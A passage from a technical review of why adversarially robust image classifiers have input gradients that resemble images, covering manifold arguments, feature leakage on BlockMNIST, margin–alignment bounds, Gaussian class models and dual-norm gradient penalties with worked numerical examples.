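$$(1-0.729)\cdot\big[(0.50,-10)-(-1.49,-10)\big]\approx(0.54,\,0).$$

This gradient is entirely tangent to the data manifold because the two scores have the same normal component, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The proof's conclusion therefore holds here even though its premise fails.

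Weaker noise widens the gap between the normal and tangent parts of the score. One standard deviation from the axis, the normal part has length $1/\sigma$, so it grows from 10 to 100 when $\sigma$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, while the tangent part stays near 0.5. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) gives the same split for data in any linear subspace. One part of the score lies within the subspace, and the other points straight back to it, with a length equal to the distance from the subspace divided by the noise variance.

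Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) prove a version for curved manifolds in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*. Under mild assumptions, as the noise goes to zero, the score at a point close to the manifold but not on it converges in direction to the direction of the nearest manifold point. The ratio of the score's tangent part to its normal part goes to zero. This happens because a step towards the manifold raises the log density much more than a step of the same length along it.

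They use this result to measure the dimension of a manifold. They make many slightly noisy copies of one data point, compute a trained diffusion model's score at each, and count the directions in which the scores hardly vary, which should be the tangent directions. For spheres of 10 and 50 dimensions in a 100-dimensional space, the method gave 11 and 51. It also found the correct dimension of 1 for a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions, where a standard linear method gave 98. The method would fail if learned scores pointed along the manifold, so its success suggests that the part of the score normal to the manifold dominates in trained networks as well as in theory.

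At a clean image the normal part is much smaller. On the axis, the score of the first class in the example is $(0.50,0)$, which is tangent. Curvature can still add a normal part, though. For data spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, when the noise is weak, the score at a point on the circle has length about $\tfrac12$ and points straight towards the centre, so it has no tangent part.

The off-manifold and energy-based accounts therefore conflict at noisy inputs, where a logit gradient cannot both match the class-conditional score and run along the manifold. The conflict disappears if the energy-based account describes the logit gradient and the off-manifold account describes the log-probability gradient, but Srinivas and colleagues use logit gradients in their experiments. They compare these gradients with class-conditional scores because, they argue, the scores and the ideal classifier's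 gradients lie on the same manifold. Measurements at noisy inputs could help decide between the two accounts.

### Classes on separate surfaces

The normal parts of the scores cancel only if both classes point back to the same surface, so they do not cancel in the earlier case of classes on parallel lines. Let one class lie on a horizontal line at height 0 and the other on a line at height 1, with the same distribution along both lines, and let $\sigma=0.5$. At height $h$, the log-odds in favour of the lower class are

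$$\frac{(h-1)^2-h^2}{2\sigma^2}=2-4h .$$

At $h=0$ the probability of the lower class is 0.881, and the vertical component of its log-probability gradient is $-4\cdot(1-0.881)\approx-0.48$. The horizontal component is zero, so the ideal gradient is perpendicular to both lines.

An ideal classifier's gradient is therefore tangent only where the competing classes share a manifold, at least locally. Photographs of two dog breeds may come close to sharing one, because intermediate animals exist, but photographs of cats and ships probably do not.

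A normal gradient can still look like an image. If the points on the two lines were photographs, the difference between a photograph and its counterpart in the other class might well be a recognisable pattern, such as a change in the shape of an ear. This counts against the "only if" in Srinivas and colleagues' hypothesis.

Later work sometimes treats tangency as settled. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses the features of adversarially trained ImageNet networks to find realistic changes that alter a classifier's decision. It cites Srinivas and colleagues for the view that off-manifold robustness forces gradients to lie approximately along the data manifold. But changing the decision often means moving from one class to another, which is where separate surfaces for different classes would matter most.

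### A letter next to a digit

To test the part of the theorem about pixels, Srinivas and colleagues built a dataset with a known distractor. Each image is 56 pixels high and 28 wide and contains an MNIST digit with the letter "A" placed at random above or below it. The letter is always the same, so it carries no information about the label. They trained one ResNet-18 normally and another adversarially, with $\ell_2$ limits of 1, 4 or 8. They added noise to the digit alone or to the letter alone and compared how strongly each network responded.

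The ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. The difference was much larger for the adversarially trained network, and its gradients looked like digits. This supports the idea that robust training makes a classifier ignore distractors.

The experiment is weaker evidence about manifolds. Pixel noise on a digit is also mostly normal to the data manifold, since it rarely produces another plausible digit, so the experiment compares two regions of the image rather than tangent and normal directions. A single letter that never varies is also about the easiest distractor to ignore.

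### Gradients that highlight the wrong block

The design follows an earlier experiment in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021). Its BlockMNIST images also consist of two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions.

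The logit gradients of the ordinary networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. The results were the same for a ResNet-18 and a simple fully connected network, for other pairs of digits, and for all ten digits together.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient shows where the digit could have been in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. To check this, they trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top. The gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted only the digit. The accuracy of these networks fell to about 55% when the digit was at the bottom, so they had learned to rely on its position.

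SmoothGrad did not remove the leakage from ordinary networks at any of the three noise levels tested, so the leakage must be part of the output's broad trend.

They also tested whether the poor gradients of ordinary networks are left over from the random starting weights, as in the two-layer networks that Melamed and colleagues analysed. On four image datasets, the gradients after training were uncorrelated with those before training and at least ten times as large. This makes leftover weights an unlikely explanation but still a possible one, because the later layers also change during training and could turn the same leftover weights into a very different gradient.

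### Why ordinary training leaks

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the data. In the smallest case, an input has ten coordinates. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, which is $1$ or $-1$, and the other nine are zero. The last five are always zero, like pixels that never carry a signal.

A classifier can add up the first five coordinates, since their sum always equals the label. Its gradient is 1 on all five, though only one carries the signal in any given input. Shah and colleagues' theorem covers infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. If training converges, it reaches a classifier with the largest worst-case output for weights of a fixed size, as in Bordt and colleagues' counterexample. Shah and colleagues show that one such classifier has a gradient of equal length on every block that ever carries the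 signal and zero on the rest. The result also holds for larger blocks and a little added noise.

The leaking gradient, $(1,1,1,1,1,0,0,0,0,0)$, is a sum of training inputs. A gradient can therefore lie in the span of the data, as expected from the argument about linear models, and still highlight the wrong part of the input.

Adversarial training makes adding up the coordinates a bad strategy. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.35 can lower all five coordinates at once and bring the sum from 1 down to $-0.75$. Shah and colleagues conjecture that a robust network instead learns a separate detector for each coordinate, of the form

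$$\max(0,\,3x_j-1)-\max(0,\,-3x_j-1),$$

which stays at zero until $x_j$ is more than $\tfrac13$ from zero. At a clean input only one detector is active, so the gradient is nonzero only at the coordinate that carries the signal. Under the same attack, the detectors add up to at least 0.75. In their experiment, a network trained against attacks of size 0.35 did have such gradients, whereas an ordinary network weighted all five coordinates equally.

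They prove that this classifier has the right gradient, but not that adversarial training finds it. As stated, the conjecture covers attacks of size close to 0.5, but with five coordinates the threshold is too low for attacks that large. An attack of size 0.45 would set off the four wrong detectors, which together would outweigh the correct one. Raising the threshold to 0.45 would fix this and keep the gradient on the right coordinate. Attacks smaller than 0.2 cannot change the sign of the sum, so adversarial training with attacks that small may leave the leakage in place.

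The gradient of an ideal classifier for noisy data also leaks into coordinates that don't contain the signal. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 and the noise is weak and Gaussian. The best reconstruction within class $1$ is the input itself. Within class $-1$, the signal must have been in one of the other four coordinates, with equal probability, so the average reconstruction has $-\tfrac14$ in each of them. The difference between the two reconstructions is 1 at the first coordinate and $\tfrac14$ at the other four. The table gives the gradients at this input, scaled to 1 at the first coordinate.

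| Classifier | First coordinate | Each of the next four | Last five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of coordinates | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ideal, weak noise | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ideal, $\sigma=1$ | 1 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Separate detectors | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This is another exception to the signal-manifold theorem. The mask for the clean data keeps only the signal coordinate, and everything it drops is zero in both classes. But the mask changes with the input, so this input's four distractor coordinates could carry the signal in an input of the other class. A classifier with separate detectors highlights the signal more cleanly than the ideal classifier does, so in this case resemblance to the ideal classifier cannot explain why robust gradients look better.

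### Photographs and their backgrounds

For real images, where nobody knows which pixels matter, Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the gradient. They kept either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked few per cent of pixels in each image, set the rest to zero, and trained new networks on the results. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the networks trained on the highest-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

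For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom pixels were more useful than the top ones whenever less than about 40% of the pixels were kept. For adversarially trained networks, the top pixels were more useful, and training against stronger attacks widened the gap. Keeping the top 20% of pixels instead of the bottom 20% changed accuracy by about $-5$, 2 and 1 percentage points for three other ordinary network designs, and by roughly 15 points after adversarial training. Part of this gain could come from the shape of the selection, because a new network can recognise an object from the outline of the pixels that remain.

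Pixels outside the object can also help a classifier. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) had workers outline the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs, then added noise to either the object or the background. Most networks were more sensitive to noise on the object, but this difference was much smaller in adversarially trained ResNets than in ordinary ones. Robust training had made the background more important relative to the object, the opposite of the result with the letter "A".

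The two results are compatible because the letter is independent of the label, whereas water makes a ship more likely. Such a background is part of the signal under the mask definition. An ideal classifier would still ignore it if the object already determined the class, but a robust classifier may have a reason to use it.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain why with a linear model. Suppose one input determines the label and a second is nearly a copy of it. The second adds no information, so an ideal classifier can use the first alone, and an $\ell_2$ attack of length $\varepsilon$ can change its output by $\varepsilon$. If the classifier averages the two inputs, the attacker has to divide the perturbation between them and can change the output by only $0.71\varepsilon$. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit,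 the attacker can change both inputs by the full $\varepsilon$, so averaging gives no protection. The second input helps against $\ell_\infty$ attacks only if it varies on a larger scale than the first.

They tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets on objects pasted onto new backgrounds, and measured how much accuracy fell when the backgrounds came from random classes instead of the object's own class. Accuracy fell more than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten networks trained with an $\ell_2$ limit, but for only five of the ten trained with an $\ell_\infty$ limit. For a ResNet-50 trained with an $\ell_2$ limit of 5, accuracy fell by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Robust training can thus move a classifier away from the ideal one, and the kind of perturbation affects how far.

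## Large margins and gradients that resemble the input

The simplest explanation of image-like gradients is based on the margin, the distance from an image to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) argue that the gradient comes to resemble the image as the margin grows. This explanation does not require an ideal classifier, a density or a manifold.

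Take a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of $f=\langle x,z\rangle$. The gradient of $f$ is $z$, and the margin is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\|z\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. For the image $x=(3,4)$, the weights $z=(1,0)$ give a margin of 3 and the weights $z=(3,4)$ give a margin of 5. No weights do better, because 5 is the length of the image. The boundary passes through the origin, so an attacker can always reach it by erasing the image.

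Now suppose a second image, $(4,3)$, belongs to the other class. The weights $(3,4)$ no longer work because they put both images in the same class. The images are only 1.41 apart, so the largest margin a classifier can achieve at both is 0.71, with $z=(-1,1)$. This gradient is the difference between the images, and its cosine with each has an absolute value of only 0.14. The formula still holds, but the resemblance is weak because the margin is small compared with the image's norm.

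The same is true of photographs. If the pixel values of a 224 by 224 colour image run from 0 to 1 and are typically about 0.5, the image has a length of about 194. A linear classifier can then have a margin of 5 with a cosine of only 0.026 between its gradient and the image. That is ten times the typical value for a random direction, but more than 99.9% of the gradient's squared length is still at right angles to the photograph.

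### Networks with and without biases

Adding a constant $b$ to $f$ can break the link entirely. With $x=(3,4)$, $z=(4,-3)$ and $b=50$, the margin is 10, yet the gradient is perpendicular to the image. Etmann and colleagues therefore distinguish the margin from the alignment,

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\langle x,\nabla f(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|},$$

which is the length of the image's component along the gradient. For a network with many classes, $f$ is the logit of the predicted class.

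The exact margin of a network is hard to compute, so they use a linear approximation that they call linearized robustness. If $i$ is the predicted class, it is

$$\tilde\rho(x)=\min_{j\ne i}\frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_j(x)\|}.$$

The numerator is the predicted class's lead over class $j$, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a perturbation can reduce that lead. Let $m=f_i-f_j$ be the lead over the class that gives the minimum. With two classes, $\nabla m$ points in the same direction as the log-probability gradient of the predicted class.

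In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every pixel value by a positive factor $a$ multiplies every logit by $a$, so $m(ax)=a\,m(x)$. Differentiating with respect to $a$ at $a=1$ gives $\langle x,\nabla m(x)\rangle=m(x)$. The linearized robustness therefore exactly equals the alignment of the image with $\nabla m$, even though the network is nonlinear.

In a network with biases, we have to scale the biases along with the pixels to get the same result. This splits the lead into an input term and a bias term:

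$$m(x)=\langle x,\nabla_x m\rangle+\beta(x),\qquad \beta(x)=\langle b,\nabla_b m\rangle,$$

where $b$ now contains all the biases, including the means that batch normalization stores. One of the detectors from Shah and colleagues' robust classifier, $\max(0,3x_j-1)$, has the value 2 at $x_j=1$, made up of an input term of 3 and a bias term of $-1$.

Etmann and colleagues derive the bound

$$\tilde\rho(x)\le\alpha(x)+\|x\|\,\left\|\frac{\nabla m}{\|\nabla m\|}-\frac{\nabla f_i}{\|\nabla f_i\|}\right\|+\frac{|\beta|}{\|\nabla m\|}.$$

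The middle term is the error from using one logit instead of the difference between two. A large margin requires the right-hand side to be large, but the error terms can make up most of it. For instance, if the logit gradients of two classes have equal length and are at right angles, the middle term is $0.77\|x\|$, far more than the margin of any real image classifier. A large margin therefore guarantees alignment only when the error terms are small. Otherwise, the bound allows a classifier to be robust without its gradients aligning with the input.

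### Robustness and alignment on MNIST and ImageNet

Etmann and colleagues produced networks of varying robustness by regularizing the gradient norm of the loss. They trained 16 small convolutional networks on MNIST, with $\lambda$ between 10 and 180,000, and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with $\lambda$ between $10^4$ and $10^7$. They then attacked 1,000 validation images per network with three methods.

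On ImageNet, median alignment rose with median robustness, whichever attack they used to measure it, and seemingly faster than in proportion. On MNIST it rose and then levelled off. (Srinivas and colleagues later found an outright decline in another kind of alignment, with estimated scores, when robustness became excessive.)

Within a single network, MNIST images with larger linearized robustness also had larger alignment, and the correlation was strong. On ImageNet, no correlation was visible in any of the networks. On both datasets, linearized robustness closely tracked the distances found by a strong attack, so the linear approximation does not explain the difference.

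The ImageNet result weakens the explanation. The median of $\langle x,\nabla f\rangle/\|\nabla f\|$ was about zero, so the gradient pointed away from the photograph about as often as towards it. As Etmann and colleagues note, the median alignment then measures only how widely these values spread. Smoother gradients alone could widen that spread. Two random vectors in the same 1,500-dimensional subspace typically have a cosine about ten times as large as two in the full space of 150,528 pixel values. If robust gradients are smooth in the way photographs are, their alignment would rise even if they were unrelated to the particular photograph.

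Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to non-linearity. On ImageNet, the median size of the input term rose from about 40% of the median lead to almost 100% as the penalty increased. They conjecture that the penalty makes these networks more linear, which strengthens the link between margin and alignment. On MNIST, the input term accounted for nearly all of the lead until the median linearized robustness reached about 2.4, then dropped below half. Alignment levelled off at about the same point, so further gains in robustness apparently depended on the biases.

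These experiments used only one way of making networks robust. Lunk and colleagues cite them as earlier evidence that adversarial training gives readable gradients, but their own explanation concerns the average size of the gradient rather than the margin at each image.

### The difference between class means

In the example with two images, the best gradient was the difference between them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) gives a similar result for whole classes. In the paper's model, the two classes are Gaussian, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Ordinary training finds the most likely mean and covariance, and the resulting classifier predicts the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Its gradient runs along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which divides each component of the mean by the variance in that direction. Directions in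 which the data vary little therefore dominate the gradient, even if the class means differ only slightly there.

For robust training, they maximise the likelihood after an attacker has moved each input by up to $\varepsilon$ in Euclidean distance. The learned mean stays the same, but for small enough $\varepsilon$ the learned covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

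where $1/\lambda$ grows with $\varepsilon$. The proof covers a slightly relaxed version of the problem, which approaches the original as the number of dimensions grows. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix matters most where the variance is small, so the narrow directions lose influence and the gradient turns towards $\mu$.

For example, let the variances be 1 and 0.01 and let $\mu=(1,0.3)$. The formula then gives these values:

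| $1/\lambda$ | Angle between gradient and $\mu$ | Distance from class mean to boundary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 71° | 0.33 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 52° | 0.64 | 95.8% |
| 1 | 19° | 0.99 | 88.7% |

Kim and colleagues' experiment with two Gaussian clouds in the plane is a special case. In more than two dimensions, the theorem guarantees a smaller angle only for the least favourable $\mu$, not for every pair of classes.

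The narrow direction in this model carries information about the label, which is why accuracy falls. Ilyas and colleagues found such information in photographs too. They perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a randomly chosen class, then gave the image that label. The new labels look wrong to a person, but a network trained on these images classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly. The patterns that ordinary networks respond to are therefore not just remnants of their random starting weights.

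The difference between class means looks very different from the image itself. Suppose the covariance is the identity matrix in 3,072 dimensions and $\mu$ has length 2. The ideal classifier's gradient then points along $\mu$, and the classifier is right 97.7% of the time. But a typical image has length about 55, almost all of it from variation within the class, so its cosine with the gradient is about 0.04. This gradient would look like a template of one class minus a template of the other, and it would be the same for every image. A deep network's gradient can change from image to image, so the network could use a different template for each kind of cat, but the Gaussian model does not cover this.

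### Gradients proportional to the input

In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) study classifiers in which the gradient of every logit at a training input is a multiple of that input. They call this property normal alignment, although "normal" here does not refer to the data manifold. They call a dataset sparse for a type of classifier if such classifiers can change the loss at one training input without affecting the loss at the others.

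The logits at $x$ are $f(x)=Jx+b$, where the rows of $J$ are the logit gradients. Walker and colleagues prove that, for sparse data, a convex loss and a limit on $\|J\|^2+\|b\|^2$ at each training input, the classifier with the lowest loss is normal-aligned. This is because any part of a gradient at right angles to $x$ increases $\|J\|^2$ without changing the output at $x$. For example, to produce an output of 5 at $x=(3,4)$ without a bias, a gradient parallel to $x$ needs a length of 1, while a gradient along the first pixel needs a length of 1.67.

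This is the trade-off argument of Srinivas and colleagues, with the single direction of the image replacing the tangent space. The two versions can contradict each other. If preprocessing gives all images the same length, they lie on a sphere around the origin, and each image's direction is perpendicular to that sphere. A gradient aligned with the image would then be entirely off the manifold.

A further theorem states that these classifiers are as robust as possible. It replaces the network at each training input by its linear approximation, and requires that the difference between two classes' biases be at most $\lambda$ times the length of the difference between their gradients. This excludes constant classifiers, whose predictions no attack can change. The largest possible margin is then $\|x\|+\lambda$, which a classifier can reach only if the differences between its gradients point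 along $x$. Real networks usually can't reach this margin, because it exceeds the image's own norm and images of other classes are often much closer than that.

Walker and colleagues also derive the gradients for the cross-entropy loss with $C$ classes. The correct class's logit gradient is a positive multiple of $x$, and every other class's is that gradient multiplied by $-1/(C-1)$. At a photograph of a dog, the gradients for "cat" and "ship" would therefore be identical. Following either would at first only fade the photograph, whereas Santurkar and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues produced features of the class they chose. A gradient proportional to the input might explain why robust gradients highlight the object, but it does not explain how they can generate features of a chosen class.

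In experiments, alignment depended on the data and the size of the network, as the theory predicts. Stronger data augmentation (random rotations, shifts and noise) lowered alignment in a fully connected network trained on 2,000 MNIST digits. Larger robustly trained networks on CIFAR-10 were more aligned than smaller ones when trained on the same amount of data. Since people usually train image classifiers on many augmented images, normal alignment may describe them only loosely.

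Walker and colleagues then penalised the squared length of all the logit gradients, which removes the parts at right angles to the input. On 1,024 MNIST digits, where networks can fit the training data long before they do well on new data, the penalty cut the number of passes through the data needed for good test performance from 2,070 to 329. This result is about the speed of learning, though, and the penalty also makes the gradients smaller.

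The direct test of robustness used tabular data instead of images. Walker and colleagues changed the initial feature weights in a kernel method, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples. Average alignment rose from 0.31 to 0.38, and the attack success rate fell from 71.6% to 68.3%. Accuracy also fell, from 84.9% to 83.2%, so this is modest support at best.

### Changing the gradient's direction

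If a gradient that resembles the input makes a classifier robust, then training a classifier to have such a gradient should work as a defence. Etmann and colleagues suggested a training penalty to encourage this resemblance, but warned that it would also shorten the gradient, which makes the penalty's effect hard to interpret.

*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to make the loss gradient point along the input, and in one version did the same for the next two layers. If the gradient is parallel to the image, small perturbations at right angles to the image leave the loss unchanged to first order. The cosine between the gradient and the image reached 0.94 on training images but only 0.47 to 0.54 on test images.

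Under standard projected gradient descent, these networks kept 73% to 75% accuracy, compared with 25% for an adversarially trained network. A stronger attack targeting particular wrong classes reduced them to 19% to 22%, below the adversarially trained network's 28%. The ordinary network fell to 0%, so alignment did seem to help somewhat. But Lin and colleagues also report 86% accuracy under AutoAttack even for the ordinary network, although one of the attacks AutoAttack normally includes reduced it to 0.1% when run separately. This inconsistency is a serious problem with the evaluation, so the results are weak evidence. They also give no reason to think that networks whose gradients resemble the input more closely are more robust than adversarially trained ones.

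Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a network's logit gradient for the correct class to match SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained network, and also penalised the gradient's length. On CIFAR-10, under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 8/255, the new network kept 14.3% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for a network trained only to have small logit gradients. A network trained on target maps with shuffled pixels kept 1.9%.

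On MNIST, shuffling more of the pixels in each target map, from 10% up to 100%, made the networks less robust, even though it also made their gradients smaller. The direction of the gradient therefore matters as well as its size. However, the targets came from a robust network and were not copies of the input, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the benefit of robust gradients in general than for the benefit of resembling the image.

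### Resemblance to the image and relevance to the class

Alignment with the input also depends on how we represent the image, although a property of the classifier should not. Take again the image $x=(3,4)$ and the gradient $(4,-3)$, which are at right angles. If we subtract 3.5 from both pixel values, as preprocessing often does, the image becomes $(-0.5,0.5)$. If we adjust the bias to compensate, every prediction, every margin and the gradient stay the same, but the absolute cosine between image and gradient rises from 0 to 0.99.

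Etmann and colleagues point out another problem, caused by blank regions in MNIST images. Background pixels have the value 0, so the gradient there adds nothing to the inner product but still adds to the gradient's length. These pixels can matter for the class. In Noack and colleagues' target maps, negative values on the background mark missing strokes that would turn a 3 into a 6 if filled in. A gradient that shows where a stroke is missing is informative, but it has a lower alignment than one that only traces the existing strokes.

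Resemblance to the input also fails to distinguish the object from irrelevant parts of the picture. Shah and colleagues used images of a digit next to a fixed pattern. A gradient that copied the whole image would have a cosine similarity of 1 with the image, while one that copied only the digit would have 0.71 if the digit and the pattern were equally strong. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit, so they did not maximise resemblance. This fits a comparison between classes better, since every class contains the same pattern.

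The newest test suggests that much of the resemblance has little to do with the class. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, compared the edges in an image with the edges in a map of the loss gradient's signs, which makes the comparison much less sensitive to pixel scaling. They tested 38 models, including ordinary classifiers and models that answer questions about images. They computed each score from only ten photographs of faces or places, which need not relate to the model's task, and used the model's own answer as the label.

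Ranking pairs of models by this score agreed with ranking them by accuracy under attack 83.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the classification models, linearized robustness agreed 79.4% of the time on the same kind of photographs. Shuffling the positions of the gradient values substantially lowered the agreement, so the spatial pattern matters. The result also depends on the settings for extracting and comparing edges. Agreement reached 97.8% with the best settings for each set of photographs, but those were chosen with knowledge of the correct ranking.

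A robust model's gradient tends to follow the edges of a picture even when the picture shows nothing the model was trained to recognise. This supports Etmann and colleagues' observation that robustness correlates with the gradient's resemblance to the input, across many more models than they tested. It is not evidence that the margin causes this correlation, and Wang and colleagues describe a general theoretical link between robustness and resemblance as an open problem.

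## Small gradients and the choice of perturbation norm

Unlike the margin explanation, which compares the gradient with the image, another explanation concerns only the gradient's size. Many classifiers may be equally accurate, and on this view robust training picks one with small gradients. The perturbations allowed in training determine how to measure that size.

### The dual norm

Let $g=\nabla_xL$ be the loss gradient at an image. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes a smooth loss by approximately $g^\top\delta=\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. If each pixel may change by at most $\varepsilon$, the worst perturbation moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, which raises the loss by $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, the worst perturbation points along $g$ and raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$.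 For any norm,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}g^\top\delta=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that limits $\delta$. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of absolute values, while $\ell_2$ is its own dual.

The gradients $(3,4)$ and $(5,0)$ both have Euclidean length 5, so an $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 for both. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.1 raises it by 0.7 for the first gradient but only 0.5 for the second. The difference grows with the number of pixels. A gradient of length 1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_1$ norm of 55, compared with 1 if concentrated on one value. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks therefore favours gradients with a few large values.

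*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images is equivalent, to first order, to adding the penalty $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\|\nabla_xL\|_*$. This approximation can fail for larger perturbations. For example, a loss of $100x^2$ has zero gradient at $x=0$, but a perturbation of 0.5 raises it by 25. In the paper's experiments, however, the first-order term seemed to dominate. Gradient norms also differed strikingly between training and test images, so penalizing gradients on training images may reduce them less on new images.

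### Breaking ties between accurate classifiers

In the earlier example with data on the line through $(2,1)$, a Euclidean penalty gives the gradient $(2,1)$ and an $\ell_1$ penalty gives $(2.5,0)$. This remains true in the limit of a very weak penalty, because these classifiers have the same loss and only the penalty distinguishes them.

Lunk and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, $f(x)=b_0+\sum_i a_i\max(0,\,w_i^\top x+b_i)$, and two classes labelled 0 and 1. Their training objective has three parts:

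$$\text{average loss}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\big(a_i^2+\|w_i\|_2^2\big).$$

The last part is weight decay. The middle part, a form of total variation, is the average amount by which an attack of size $\varepsilon$ can move the output towards the wrong label. For the loss $|f(x)-y|$ and outputs between 0 and 1, the first two parts add up to exactly the loss under attack. If the label is 0, for instance, the loss equals the output, so the highest loss an attack can reach is $f(x)$ plus the increase it achieves. With cross-entropy, the objective is a variant of adversarial training that resembles TRADES.

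The theorem lets the number of examples $n$ and the number of neurons $m$ go to infinity while $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. It requires

$$\frac{\log^{3/2}n}{\varepsilon\sqrt n}\to0,\qquad \frac{1}{\varepsilon\sqrt m}\to0,\qquad \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}\to\alpha,$$

with $\alpha$ positive and finite. Choosing $m=n$ and $\varepsilon=\lambda=n^{-1/3}$ meets all three conditions. The average loss over $n$ examples has a sampling error of about $1/\sqrt n$, and a network with $m$ neurons approximates its target to within about $1/\sqrt m$. Both errors must become small relative to $\varepsilon$, or they would drown out the penalty. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes somewhat more than four times as many examples and neurons.

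Under these conditions, with probability 1, some subsequence of the best networks converges to a classifier that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises

$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,p(x)\,dx+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

The first term is the average size of the gradient of $f$. The second, the Barron semi-norm, measures the complexity of $f$ as the smallest weight-decay penalty among networks of any width that compute it. For a linear classifier $f=w^\top x+b$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the sum is $\|w\|_1+\alpha\|w\|_2$, which resembles penalties that statisticians use to set many weights to zero. For a non-linear classifier, the sum favours gradients that are zero at many inputs and concentrated on a few pixels at the others.

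The proof subtracts the lowest possible expected loss from the objective and divides the result by $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ tends to zero, this rescaled objective grows without limit for any classifier with a higher expected loss, so only the penalties distinguish the classifiers that attain the lowest loss. The theorem describes networks that minimise the objective, or come close enough, but does not show that gradient descent finds them.

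### A density that is positive everywhere

Besides mild conditions on the loss, Lunk and colleagues assume for their theorem that each class has a continuous density and that the overall input density is positive throughout the region they consider. These density assumptions rule out a low-dimensional data manifold, whereas the trade-off argument of Srinivas and colleagues depends on all data lying on one.

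Because the density is positive, the penalty also has very little effect on the limit. With cross-entropy, the expected loss at any input with positive density is strictly convex in the output, so only one function that the networks can approach minimises the expected loss. The theorem therefore gives the same limit for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. With the loss $|f(x)-y|$, more than one output minimises the expected loss only where the two classes are equally probable. The theorem does not cover finite $\varepsilon$ or regions without data, where the perturbation norm can still matter for classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

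Lunk and colleagues illustrate the selection with points in the plane. In a central square both labels are equally likely, and the surroundings force the decision boundary to run from one corner of the square to the opposite one. Training with $\ell_\infty$ attacks gave a boundary with stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient has only one nonzero component, while $\ell_2$ attacks gave a roughly diagonal boundary. The theory explains the diagonal boundary better than the axis-parallel stretches. If the square has side 1, the diagonal has Euclidean length 1.41, and a path made of axis-parallel steps has length 2. In the measure of length for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, both have length 2, so average gradient size alone does not favour the axis-parallel stretches over a diagonal.

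### How sparse the gradients are

To measure sparsity in images, Lunk and colleagues use Hoyer's index for a vector $v$ with $d$ entries,

$$\frac{\sqrt d-\|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt d-1},$$

which is 0 if all entries have the same absolute value and 1 if only one entry is nonzero. They trained two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden neurons to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The index was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the total-variation objective.

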